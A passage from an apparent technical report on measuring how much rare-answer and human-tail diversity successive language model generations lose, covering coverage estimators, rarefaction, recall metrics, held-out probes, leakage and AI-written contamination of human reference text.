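| 0.01% | 30,000 | 470,000 |

Pooling rare answers reduces the number of samples needed. Ten answers that each make up 1% of the output have a combined share of 10%, and according to the first row, about 430 samples per generation would be enough to detect a halving of that share. But the combined share can stay level while one rare answer replaces another, so pooling works best when the list of answers is fixed in advance from the human reference. In the instrument example, the combined share of the ten human answers falls from 10% to 4% to zero, while the share of all rare answers stays the same.

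These figures assume independent samples, which is a problem when one response contains many claims. Wright and colleagues extracted roughly 41 claims per response, so 200 responses give about 8,000 claims, but claims from the same response are not independent. Ecologists have the same problem with organisms caught in the same trap or net. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) treat the trap as the unit of sampling and record only whether each species is present in it. An audit can do the same by counting how many responses contain a claim rather than how many times the claim appears.

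### Missing mass and coverage

An auditor often has no list of rare answers to look for and needs to know how much a sample has missed. The missing mass is the total probability of all outputs that do not appear in the sample. It is also the chance that the next output will be new. Coverage is 1 minus the missing mass.

Missing mass seems impossible to estimate, because it concerns things nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimator, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines formally, is simply the fraction of samples that occur exactly once:

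estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of classes seen once. To see why this works, suppose we set aside one sample at random. Its class is missing from the other samples exactly when that class was seen only once, and the chance of picking such a sample is f₁/n.

Chao and Jost's estimator, which Wright and colleagues use, adds a small correction based on f₂, the number of classes seen twice:

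coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

If 200 samples include 40 classes seen once and 10 seen twice, f₁/n is 0.20 and the term in square brackets is 7,960/7,980, or 0.997. Coverage is therefore 1 − 0.1995, or about 0.80, so roughly one in five further outputs would belong to a class the auditor hasn't yet seen. The bracketed term barely changes the result here but has a larger effect in very small samples.

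The true missing mass varies from one set of samples to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives an upper bound of exp(−ε²n) on the chance that it exceeds its average by ε or more, where n is the number of samples. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 13.5% with 200 samples and below 0.005% with 1,000.

A missing mass of 20% could be spread over 40 classes at 0.5% each or 2,000 at 0.01% each, so it does not determine how many classes are missing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) treats estimating the missing mass and estimating the number of missing classes as separate problems. Estimating how many new classes a larger sample would contain requires other methods, such as the Good–Toulmin estimator.

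Both coverage formulas depend heavily on f₁, the count most vulnerable to classification errors. In genetics, a misread DNA sequence looks like a species seen once, which inflates measured diversity. Chiu and Chao's *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* corrects for this by replacing the observed number of singletons with an estimate. Missed paraphrases inflate f₁ in the same way. If 10 of the 40 singletons above were rewordings of common answers, coverage would be about 0.85 instead of 0.80. Refusals can also inflate f₁, because a model may word them in many ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts all "I don't know" responses into one class before estimating missing mass, and an audit can treat refusals the same way.

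### Comparing generations at equal coverage

Drawing the same number of samples from each generation understates differences in diversity. Suppose one generation has 200 equally likely answers and the next has 100. On average, 100 samples from each would contain 79 different answers from the earlier generation and 63 from the later one. The number of possible answers has halved, but the observed number falls by only 20%, because the samples cover 63% of the later model's answers and only 39% of the earlier model's. Drawing 200 samples from the earlier generation raises its coverage to 63% as well. The expected number of different answers is then 127, which gives the correct ratio of 2 to 1.

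Beetle counts from two forest sites show how much this can matter. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, used 976 beetles from young, regrown forest and 237 from old forest.

| Basis of comparison | Species in old forest | Species in young forest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles collected | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | 112 | 70 | 1.60 |
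| Equal coverage (0.65 each) | 112 | 31 | 3.58 |

The raw counts rank the wrong forest as more diverse. Comparing samples of equal size corrects the ranking but understates the difference, because 237 beetles cover 85% of the young forest's population and only 65% of the old forest's. Just 56 beetles from the young forest are enough to match the old forest's 65% coverage. Reducing a sample in this way is called rarefaction, which calculates the diversity expected in a smaller random subsample.

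Language models differ by at least as much. Wright and colleagues found that coverage ranged from 20% to 80% across models at 200 responses per topic. Coverage for web search, which they used as a comparison, was usually below 20%. Comparing models at 200 responses each would have favored those with less to discover, so the researchers rarefied every model's claims to the lowest coverage any model reached on that topic. They left search results below that level unchanged, so their figures for search are a lower bound.

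Rarefying a sample from 80% coverage to 20% discards most of the rare claims that the auditor wanted to compare, so it is better to collect more responses from the generation with low coverage. Extrapolation can also help, but Chao and colleagues found their estimators accurate only over a short range. The report should state the coverage level next to the result, because the result can depend on it. For the beetles, the ratio rises from 3.58 at a coverage of 0.65 to about 4.7 at 0.83, where the old-forest figure is an extrapolation.

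### Recall as tail retention

Coverage describes how complete a sample from one model is. An auditor must compare the model's output with human text to find out how much of the human tail the model retains. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted two measures from image generation for this comparison. Precision is the share of the model's output that falls within the range of human text. Recall is the share of human text that falls within the range of the model's output.

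In the instrument example, generation 2 has a precision and a recall of 90%, because it gives all the common answers. Its tail retention, which is recall over the ten rare human answers alone, is zero. Overall recall can hide this loss, just as perplexity does. Le Bronnec and colleagues recommend a similar breakdown for fairness, with separate scores for groups such as ethnic minorities.

Recall by this definition also counts an answer as kept if the model can produce it at all. An answer that has fallen from 1% to 0.01% of outputs still counts if the sample is large enough to include it. For known answers, the auditor can instead require a minimum share, such as half the original.

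Longer texts have no fixed list of answers to check against, so researchers have to estimate the range. Le Bronnec and colleagues converted 4,000 human texts and 4,000 model outputs into embeddings, then drew a ball around each one, reaching its fourth-nearest neighbor in the same set. A human text counts towards recall if it lies inside any ball around a model output. In a test with one Llama 2 chat model, the scores levelled off at about 3,000 samples. Across the models they compared, chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than their base models.

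Drawing the balls around generated outputs causes a serious problem when samples differ in size, because recall can rise as the sample shrinks. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) removed 80% of a set of generated brain scans at random, and recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. The remaining images were further from their neighbors, so the balls around them grew and took in more real scans. When the researchers instead drew the balls around the real scans and counted how many contained a generated image, the score fell from 0.384 to 0.152. Random removal imitates a smaller sample more than the loss of particular kinds of image, but the same problem applies to text embeddings. The balls should therefore be drawn around the texts in the fixed human reference, and every generation should contribute the same number of outputs.

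Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data. One test removed nine of ten clusters one at a time, and another gradually shrank all nine together. The standard nearest-neighbor recall detected the one-by-one removal but failed the gradual shrinkage test, which is closer to how a lineage would narrow. Only two of the six diversity measures met the basic requirement of responding in the right direction in both tests, and one of them was the version with balls around the real data. All six were sensitive to dataset size, and the researchers consider none of them fit for judging whether a model is good in absolute terms.

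There is some disagreement about whether the score should fall when a generator reproduces every real cluster and then adds invented ones. The score from the version with balls around the real data does fall, which counted as a failure in another of the tests. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), whose own measure also falls, argues that it should, because with a fixed number of outputs every invented item leaves one fewer for the real clusters. This is a reasonable position for an audit, since a user who draws a fixed number of answers does see less of the human range. But a fall in the score may come from added novelty or from lost answers, so precision has to be reported as well. Even then, *CADMA* (2026) points out that two generators can have similar recall for different reasons.

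### Getting by with fewer samples

Tests that need about 4,700 samples per answer are hard to run across hundreds of prompts. An auditor can reduce the number of samples with stratified probes, which are prompts restricted to a rare group of answers. Suppose 5% of answers to "name a musical instrument" are bowed string instruments, and 20% of those are violas, so that violas make up 1% of all answers. If the auditor asks for a bowed string instrument instead, about 200 samples per generation are enough to detect a halving of the viola's share from 20% to 10%. Detecting a halving in the share of bowed string instruments as a group takes about 900 answers to the general question. The two tests together need about 1,100 samples per generation.

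However, a narrow probe shows only that the model can still give an answer. Finding out whether users will see that answer unprompted requires the general question, because a model may readily name the viola when asked about bowed instruments but never mention it otherwise. The shares within the narrow probe may also differ from those within the general question.

If the model's token probabilities are accessible, the auditor can avoid most of the sampling. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the answer's exact probability, which thousands of samples would only approximate. The auditor can score whole human-written texts the same way. For short answers, the auditor has to add up the probabilities of every wording that counts as the same answer. If the model reasons before it answers, the answer's probability depends on that reasoning, so some sampling is still necessary.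 And if the service discards unlikely tokens, an answer with a calculated probability of 1% may never reach a user.

Where sampling is the only option, the auditor can sample in stages. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* checked each final model after 8,192 samples and continued to 32,768, 131,072 and at most 524,288 if the result was still unclear. Clear cases then need fewer samples, and only models close to the threshold need the large ones. The stopping rule has to allow for the repeated checks, since each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

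## Fixed references and held-out human-written probes

Four in five time metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' new set mention a river, but that share alone does not show that the models have a narrow range. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the image may dominate human answers too. Models that had lost other images could produce the same share as models that imitated people faithfully. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the outputs with a reference, and each possible reference leaves some changes undetected.

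| Reference | What the comparison can show | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers to the same prompts | Whether the model's range is narrower than people's | Loss of answers that the sampled people never gave |
| Other human text | Whether the model still covers the range of human writing | Loss of range on one particular question |
| Web search results | Whether a user meets fewer claims than someone who searches | Loss of claims that the search results lack |
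| First generation measured | How much the lineage has lost since then | Losses before that generation |
| Previous generation | What the latest release changed | Small losses that add up over many releases |
| Other current models | How conventional the model's answers are | Narrowing that all the models share |

Other current models are the hardest reference to use over time. If every model narrows equally, their ranking stays the same. The raw surprisal score does change, but the auditor can't tell which models' answers changed. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between oak and maple. It scores 1 bit when the other models do the same. If the others shift to answering oak 95% of the time, its score rises to 2.2 bits even though its own answers haven't changed.

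Parikh therefore freezes each snapshot of the comparison answers, and also checked how fast the answers change. In July 2026, and again in September and October, 41 models answered the same 31 prompts. The two sets of answers differed by 0.031 bits per category (identical distributions score 0), barely above the noise floor of 0.028 measured between random halves of the same runs. Both sets came from the same models, though, and a comparison group that includes new releases could change faster.

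For models with public training data, the training text can serve as the human text. Wu and Farnia made this comparison and found a shortfall in the effective number of outputs of 12% for OLMo and about 8% for two other open families, Pythia and GPT-Neo. This comparison isolates what the model failed to reproduce, but it can't show that the corpus itself became narrower. A model that perfectly reproduced a corpus with half the variety of the last one would show no shortfall.

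An audit of a model lineage can compare each generation with a fixed human reference and a permanent early baseline, and with the previous generation to locate the release in which a change occurred. If the audit uses web search results, as Wright and colleagues did, it has to save them once and reuse them, because the search engine and the web both change.

### Sampling answers and scoring passages

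A probe is a fixed prompt or human-written text that is kept out of training and given to every generation of the model. Auditors can use probes in two ways, which require different kinds of access.

The first way is to send a fixed prompt many times and analyse the answers. Ordinary access to the service is enough, and the result reflects what users get. The second is to give the model a passage that a person wrote and record the probability it assigns to each token. This requires the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for supplied text. It shows what the model still treats as possible, including passages far too rare to turn up in any sample. The usual score is the average loss per token,

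loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens in the passage. (If two generations split text into different tokens, the auditor needs a common unit, such as loss per character.)

Over many passages, the loss approaches the entropy of human writing plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. The divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to things that people write. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so if the passages stay fixed, a rise in loss from one generation to the next is evidence that the model has moved away from that kind of writing.

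Because an average can hide worse results on rare text, the auditor should group the passages in advance by rarity, dialect or viewpoint and report each group's loss separately. Suppose 90% of the tokens are from mainstream passages and 10% are from dialect passages. In the next generation, the mainstream loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 and the dialect loss rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The overall loss improves from 3.10 to 3.06, even though a typical dialect token is now 39% less likely and a typical 20-token dialect sentence is about 22,000 times less likely.

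A model's loss on human passages reveals little about what the model adds. If a model moves 10% of its probability to invented answers and scales all the human answers down equally, the loss on each human answer rises by only 0.105. Detecting the invented answers requires sampling from the model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used a sample-based measure, MAUVE, alongside loss. MAUVE groups human texts and model outputs into clusters of similar embeddings, then compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. The score is 1 if the shares match, and it falls if the model misses clusters that people use or fills clusters that people rarely use. A model could still lose a dialect without affecting the score if that dialect shares a cluster with mainstream text.

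### Human text before and after post-training

Kang's team tested whether language models can stand in for human speakers. They gave seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and requests to chatbots. A model that matched the human distribution would assign about the same probability to the real next turn as to its own samples. The base models came close. The instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to the human ones.

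Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, applied the same idea to fiction with 28 open-weight models. Each model received the beginning of a story, from *The New Yorker* or from writing workshops, and wrote the next sentence. Sui then compared the model's loss on its own sentence with its loss on the author's. A second measure, the context gap, concerns how much the preceding story raises the log-probability of the next sentence. It is the increase for the author's sentence minus the increase for the model's own, so a more negative gap means that the author departs further from what the story suggests. These are the median results for four models on the *New Yorker* stories:

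| Model | Loss ratio (human ÷ model), base | Loss ratio, instruction-tuned | Context gap, base | Context gap, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | −2.06 | −1.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | −1.72 | −1.56 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | −1.81 | −2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2.49 | −2.60 |

Post-training moved three of the four models away from human fiction as measured by the loss ratio, but it moved two of those three slightly closer as measured by the context gap. The ratio is less reliable because it also rises when the model's own text becomes more predictable. If the loss on the human sentence stays at 3.3 and the loss on the model's sentence falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.3, even though the human sentence is as likely as before. An audit should therefore report the two losses separately.

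Sui's software also returned exact probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. It gave every other token an estimate of about 0.14 times the lowest of those 20 probabilities. A token could therefore become a hundred times less likely and still get the same estimate, so an audit of rare outputs needs probabilities for the full vocabulary.

The two studies differ in their results for base models, which scored human conversation as almost exactly as surprising as their own but human fiction as more than twice as surprising. The kind of text probably explains some of the difference, since literary authors often avoid the expected next sentence. Scoring a fixed set of passages across generations is therefore more informative than testing whether one generation scores human text and its own as equally surprising.

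### How people answer the same prompts

Psychologists have collected human answers to short category prompts for decades. In studies of category norms, participants list members of a category, such as trees, and researchers record how many people name each member and how many name it first. Parikh compared the census answers with each person's first answer in the norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. The two surveys share 20 categories.

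| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top answer, 20 categories | 36% | 69% |
| Answers with a share above 5%, 20 categories | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Share of the top answer, 14 categories, one vote per model | 34% | 75% |
| Effective number of answers, 14 categories, one vote per model | 8.9 | 2.2 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, the models answered oak 95% of the time and people 31%. Common human alternatives were almost absent from the models' answers. For example, 14% of people named orange as a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. But the models rarely invented answers. In the one-vote comparison, 92% of their votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

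Parikh gave each model one vote because each person contributed one answer, while each model contributed eight. But the vote was the model's most frequent answer, which removes variety within the model. If every model said oak 60% of the time and maple 40%, oak would get every vote. Picking one random answer per model would be closer to what people did, and on average it would give the same shares as the full pool. So the 69% is the fairer figure to compare with people, and the effective number of 2.2 probably overstates the difference.

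Naming a country was the clearest exception. About 66% of the participants named their own country, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers were concentrated because the participants all lived in the same country, so a model that matched them more closely would not serve users elsewhere any better. Distance from a human reference is a reason to investigate, but whether it is harmful depends on the question.

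These norms also have limits as a reference. The participants were US undergraduates, and Parikh expects a broader population to give more varied answers. People listed as many items as they could, whereas models were told to give one word. Categories with an obvious leading answer are overrepresented among the shared ones, since the models' median top share was 58% across all 96 categories.

Where people live affects their answers in some categories far more than in others. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, describe an earlier comparison in which Londoners' leading sports were soccer, rugby and tennis, while Americans' were American football, baseball and basketball. Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, surveyed 1,011 Australians aged 18 to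 85. For items that appeared in both the Australian results and Banks and Connell's UK results, the correlation between frequencies was 0.92 for precious stones but only 0.43 for birds. The blue tit ranked second among birds in the UK but did not appear on the Australian list. Categories that vary little between populations suit a general audit, and the others need reference data from the people who use the model.

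The size of the human sample matters too. Banks and Connell's norms come from 60 people. An answer that 1% of the population would give is missing from a sample of 60 about 55% of the time, so norms of that size can establish the common answers but not the rare ones.

### Human answers to open-ended prompts

Longer answers are harder to collect. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found usable ones in OpenAssistant2, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers each, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarity between answers to the same prompt was as follows:

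| Pairs of answers | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The first and last rows compare responses from one model with responses from several people. This comparison is relevant if many users consult the same model, but the human figure mixes differences between people with variation in what one person might write, because a person can't answer the same prompt 50 times as if for the first time. Comparing different models with different people avoids this mismatch and gives a gap of 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between one model and several people.

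Model answers were about four times as long as human ones, which could have distorted the result. To check, the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters for two measures, one based on shared character sequences and the other on a second embedding model. The gap between one model and different people barely changed on either.

Only in Basque were answers from different people more alike than answers from different models. This may not mean the models had more ideas in Basque, because it was also among the three languages they translated into worst. Some very small models wrote incoherent text outside English, which lowered their similarity scores. Comparisons with a human baseline therefore still need quality checks.

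Schaeffer and colleagues had to leave open how much a shared style contributed to the similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between models' different ideas. The human average from the same embedding model is lower, at 0.657, even though it includes pairs of people who had the same idea. This is only weak evidence of a shared style, because the two studies differ in prompts, languages and answer lengths.

Three answers per prompt are enough to estimate average similarity over hundreds of prompts, because the expected similarity of a pair doesn't depend on how many answers there are. But three are far too few to show which answers are rare.

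### Small changes in wording

Replacing a word in a prompt with a near-synonym can change the result more than a new generation does. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", diamond made up 30% of the answers. When the prompt used the norms' wording, "a precious stone", diamond made up 88%. The first figure comes from all 105 models and the second from an earlier panel of 44. The difference in panels is unlikely to explain the gap, because in July sapphire was the top answer to "gemstone" for 41 of those 44 models.

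Format instructions can also affect the answers. When limited to one word, the models named Picasso most often as a painter, 59% of the time. Without the limit, they most often named Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because the limit favors painters known by a single name. Asking for something rare tends to produce a different common answer. The panel of 44 models named only 4 different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers to the second question.

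Open-ended prompts are just as sensitive to wording. Schaeffer's team tried five alternatives to the metaphor prompt, including the instruction to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Each scored higher on diversity than the original in 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons across topics and measures. An auditor who improved the prompts between two audits could easily mistake the resulting rise in diversity for a recovery in the model.

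The auditor should therefore store the exact text of every prompt. Published descriptions aren't always precise enough. For example, the main text of *Artificial Hivemind* gives its best-known prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but the released prompt file has "involving time". Fixing several wordings of each question at the start and reporting the results for each separately also helps, because a decline that appears under all of them is more likely to reflect a change in the model's range than an accident of phrasing.

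### Leakage, rotation and training to the test

A probe stops working as a held-out test if it enters the training data. If a model has memorised a human passage, its loss on that passage falls, which can hide a decline on similar writing. The *New Yorker* stories in Sui's study date from 2010 to 2019, so some may have been in the models' training data. If so, the study understates how surprising such fiction is to a model. Leaked model answers could have the opposite effect by reinforcing the most common answers. Parikh has published all the prompts and transcripts, which lets others check the results but also makes this material available for training.

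To guard against leakage, an auditor can keep two sets of probes, a public one for replication and a private one of the same kind. A provider can still log any private probes sent to its service, but scoring the passages on a local copy of the weights avoids this. To test for leakage, the auditor can add new passages that match the old ones in genre, difficulty and group. If the loss drops on the old passages but not on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

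Private probes also become less useful over time, so the auditor has to replace some of them. Suppose a generation has an effective number of 4.0 on the old set and 5.0 on the new one, and its successor scores 4.5 on the new set. Diversity fell by 10% on the new set, but comparing the successor's 4.5 with the earlier generation's 4.0 on the old set would give a false gain of 12.5%. If the ratio between scores on the two sets is the same for both generations, the successor would score about 4.0 × 4.5/5.0 = 3.6 on the old set.

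This calculation requires running both sets on the same generation, which is impossible once a provider has withdrawn it. The alternative is to keep some prompts in every version. Parikh kept all 31 original prompts when expanding the census to 96. Three models, including Claude 3 Haiku, have answers only to those 31, so they can be compared with the newer results only on the shared prompts. Rankings based on the 31 prompts correlate at 0.92 with rankings based on each model's full set. The shared prompts preserve the order of the models well, but a score on 31 prompts is not interchangeable with a score on 96. Changes over time should therefore be calculated from the shared prompts alone.

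Even without a leak, a developer can train towards a published measure. Surprisal rewards unusual answers rather than varied ones, so a model could score highly by naming the same obscure cheese every time. Kang and colleagues cite an example from simulating human users, where training a model to score well with a judge model lowered the probability it assigned to real human replies.

About 46% of the models' answers to "Pick a word" were "serendipity". Parikh predicts that after publication, new releases will give that word less often, or vary more across the whole set of prompts, than the earlier trend implies. Later audits can test this prediction, but such a change could reflect either a real increase in range or training on the test. If scores rise on the public prompts but stay flat on private prompts of the same kind, training on the test is the more likely explanation.

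## How human reference text ages and absorbs AI writing

A fixed human reference makes generations comparable, but each year it represents current users less well. The category norms that Parikh used record what US undergraduates answered in about 2004. If people have since stopped giving an answer, a model that also stops giving it appears to have lost part of the human tail. An answer that came into use after 2004 looks like something the model invented. Answers about car brands and news events go out of date faster than answers about trees. Loss on fixed passages has the same weakness. A generation trained on newer text may predict old reports less well simply because language and events have changed.

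Newer reference text represents current language better but probably contains more AI writing. Any text collected since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 may include some, which would make the reference more like the models it is supposed to test.

This conflict contributed to the end of wordfreq, a dataset of word frequencies in over 40 languages. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* lists social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text among wordfreq's sources. Robyn Speer, who created wordfreq, stopped updating it in 2024 and left the data as they stood in 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." For example, ChatGPT used "delve" so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. Speer also had reasons unrelated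 to contamination. X and Reddit no longer offered their data freely, and Speer did not want to do work that could benefit generative AI.

Frozen frequencies are still useful as a record of language before ChatGPT, but they can't show whether a model's vocabulary matches current usage.

### How much of the web AI has written

The broadest recent estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The study used Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In July 2026, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, the study's cutoff. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

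The 35% figure is more relevant to a new reference, but it comes only from the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, and these don't represent the whole sample. The share of AI text also depends on the source. In early 2026 it was 9.4% for .com pages, 4.6% for .org pages and about 1% for .edu and .gov pages. A reference made up of university and government pages would contain little AI text, but it would cover only a narrow kind of writing.

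Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages by the month they first appeared in the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph of each, leaving out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By the first half of 2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's matching 35% adds less support than it seems to, because it covers everything published since late 2022 rather than only pages new in 2025, and both figures rely on detectors from the same company. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) mentions a higher estimate from Graphite Growth, which found that AI now writes as many online articles as people do, but that estimate covers only articles.

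Both teams also report evidence on detection errors. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written, when almost none must have been. If it wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses no AI pages, the 10% for July 2026 implies a true share of about 9%. If it misses some AI pages, the true share is higher.

The Pew Research Center also compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial model on 62,370 pages. The two models agreed on 96% of the pages, but most of those were pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both models flagged equal shares, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% of pages, and that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the verdicts on single pages, which an auditor would need in order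 to remove AI pages from a reference.

Dolezal's team tested its detectors on 20 human and 20 AI texts at each length. Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but a perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were more similar to each other than other pages were, with average similarities of 0.070 and 0.053. Months with more AI text also had higher similarity overall, although anything else that changed steadily over the three years studied could produce the same correlation. AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and similarity of style. Reference text from the web that includes AI writing may therefore lose variety in content and tone while its style looks as varied as before.

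### AI use by crowd workers

An auditor can avoid web text by paying people to answer the probes, but some of those people will use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded their pilot of human answers to three prompts because they suspected this had happened.

Rates of suspected AI use by survey participants vary greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm which answers AI had written.

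Some higher figures for Prolific measure something broader. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. People also copy or paste for reasons other than using AI, and 31% of Xu and Malkin's participants did so at least once. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help with open-ended answers. The share of answers written with such help could be much lower, because the 34% counts people.

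*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, without relying on a detector. It linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approved them. The method misses use of other chatbots and covers only people who donated their histories. If a few heavy users produce most AI-assisted submissions, accepting only one answer per person limits their effect on a reference.

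Prolific's own study also found little AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not given outside researchers access to its detection tool.

AI answers can make a human reference look either more or less varied. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would choose to have dinner with. Of the 153 people not flagged for suspected AI use, 40% chose someone close to them, such as a relative, and only one chose a scientist. Of the 46 who were flagged, 28% chose someone close to them and 35% chose a scientist. Pooling the two groups raises the share of scientists from under 1% to almost 9%, so a model that often named a scientist such as Alan Turing would look more human than it is. Part of the difference between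 the groups may come from the platforms, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk.

On a longer question, by contrast, flagged answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others. But the flagged answers were also more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the others.

### People who adopt AI vocabulary

Even text that people write without help may reflect AI. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. The analysis attributes the rise to ChatGPT, using comparison data to estimate how common the words would have been without it.

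Some of those speakers may have been reading AI-written scripts, so unscripted speech is better evidence of imitation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in most AI-associated words in unscripted speech too, but it had no such comparison and could not establish the cause. Some of the words may already have been spreading, and AI may have sped up the change.

No provenance check can remove this influence, because a person chose the word. Whether it counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the audit. If the auditor wants to know whether a model matches people today, the new usage belongs in the reference. If the auditor wants to know whether AI has reduced the range of human expression, a current reference has moved in the same direction as the models, and the auditor can see the change only by using older text.

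Imitation also complicates estimates that rely on typical AI words. One analysis in the same summary used excess vocabulary to estimate that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Abstracts by people who had only picked up the words would count towards that figure. The words also become less useful as a signal over time. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that the rate of AI-typical words rose from 11.9 to 25.7 per 10,000 between early 2023 and early 2024, and was still only 26.0 in early 2026. An auditor who tracked only those words would have concluded that contamination stopped growing in 2024, but between early 2024 and early 2026 the rate of em dashes doubled and the share of .com pages with signs of AI writing rose from 3.8% to 9.4%.

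### How contamination biases the comparison

Suppose that people give the top answer with share h, models give it with share m, and a fraction r of the reference is AI text. Then

share in the reference = (1 − r)h + rm

measured gap = (1 − r)(m − h)

Parikh's averages for the top answer's share were 36% for people and 69% for models, a gap of 33 percentage points. If 30% of the human reference is AI text, the top answer's share in the reference becomes 0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 69%, or about 46%. The gap shrinks to 23 points even though the models haven't changed.

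| AI share of the reference | Top answer's share in the reference | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 33 points |
| 8%, as flagged on Prolific | 39% | 30 points |
| 30% | 46% | 23 points |
| 84%, as flagged on Mechanical Turk | 64% | 5 points |

If the auditor keeps refreshing the reference, this bias can make an unchanged model seem more varied. When the reference's AI share rises from 10% to 30%, for example, the gap falls from 30 points to 23. The bias can also hide further narrowing. If a new generation's top share rises from 69% to 76% over the same period, and the AI text in the reference comes from older models, the gap stays at 30 points.

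An auditor who knows r, the AI share of the reference text, can divide the measured gap by 1 − r to recover the true gap. However, estimates of r are rarely precise. If the measured gap is 23 points and r is between 20% and 40%, the true gap is between 29 and 38 points.

The calculation assumes that people and models share the same top answer, and that the AI text in the reference resembles the output of the model under audit. People and models shared a top answer in only five of the 14 categories for which Parikh had full human data. Where their top answers differ, AI text in the reference can widen the gap between the models' top share and the reference's. Suppose people answer A 36% of the time and B 10%, while models answer A 5% of the time and B 69%. With 30% AI text, the reference contains 27% A and 28% B. Its top share falls from 36% to 28%, so the gap grows from 33 points to 41. Tracking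 one named answer avoids this problem, because the formula applies to any single answer.

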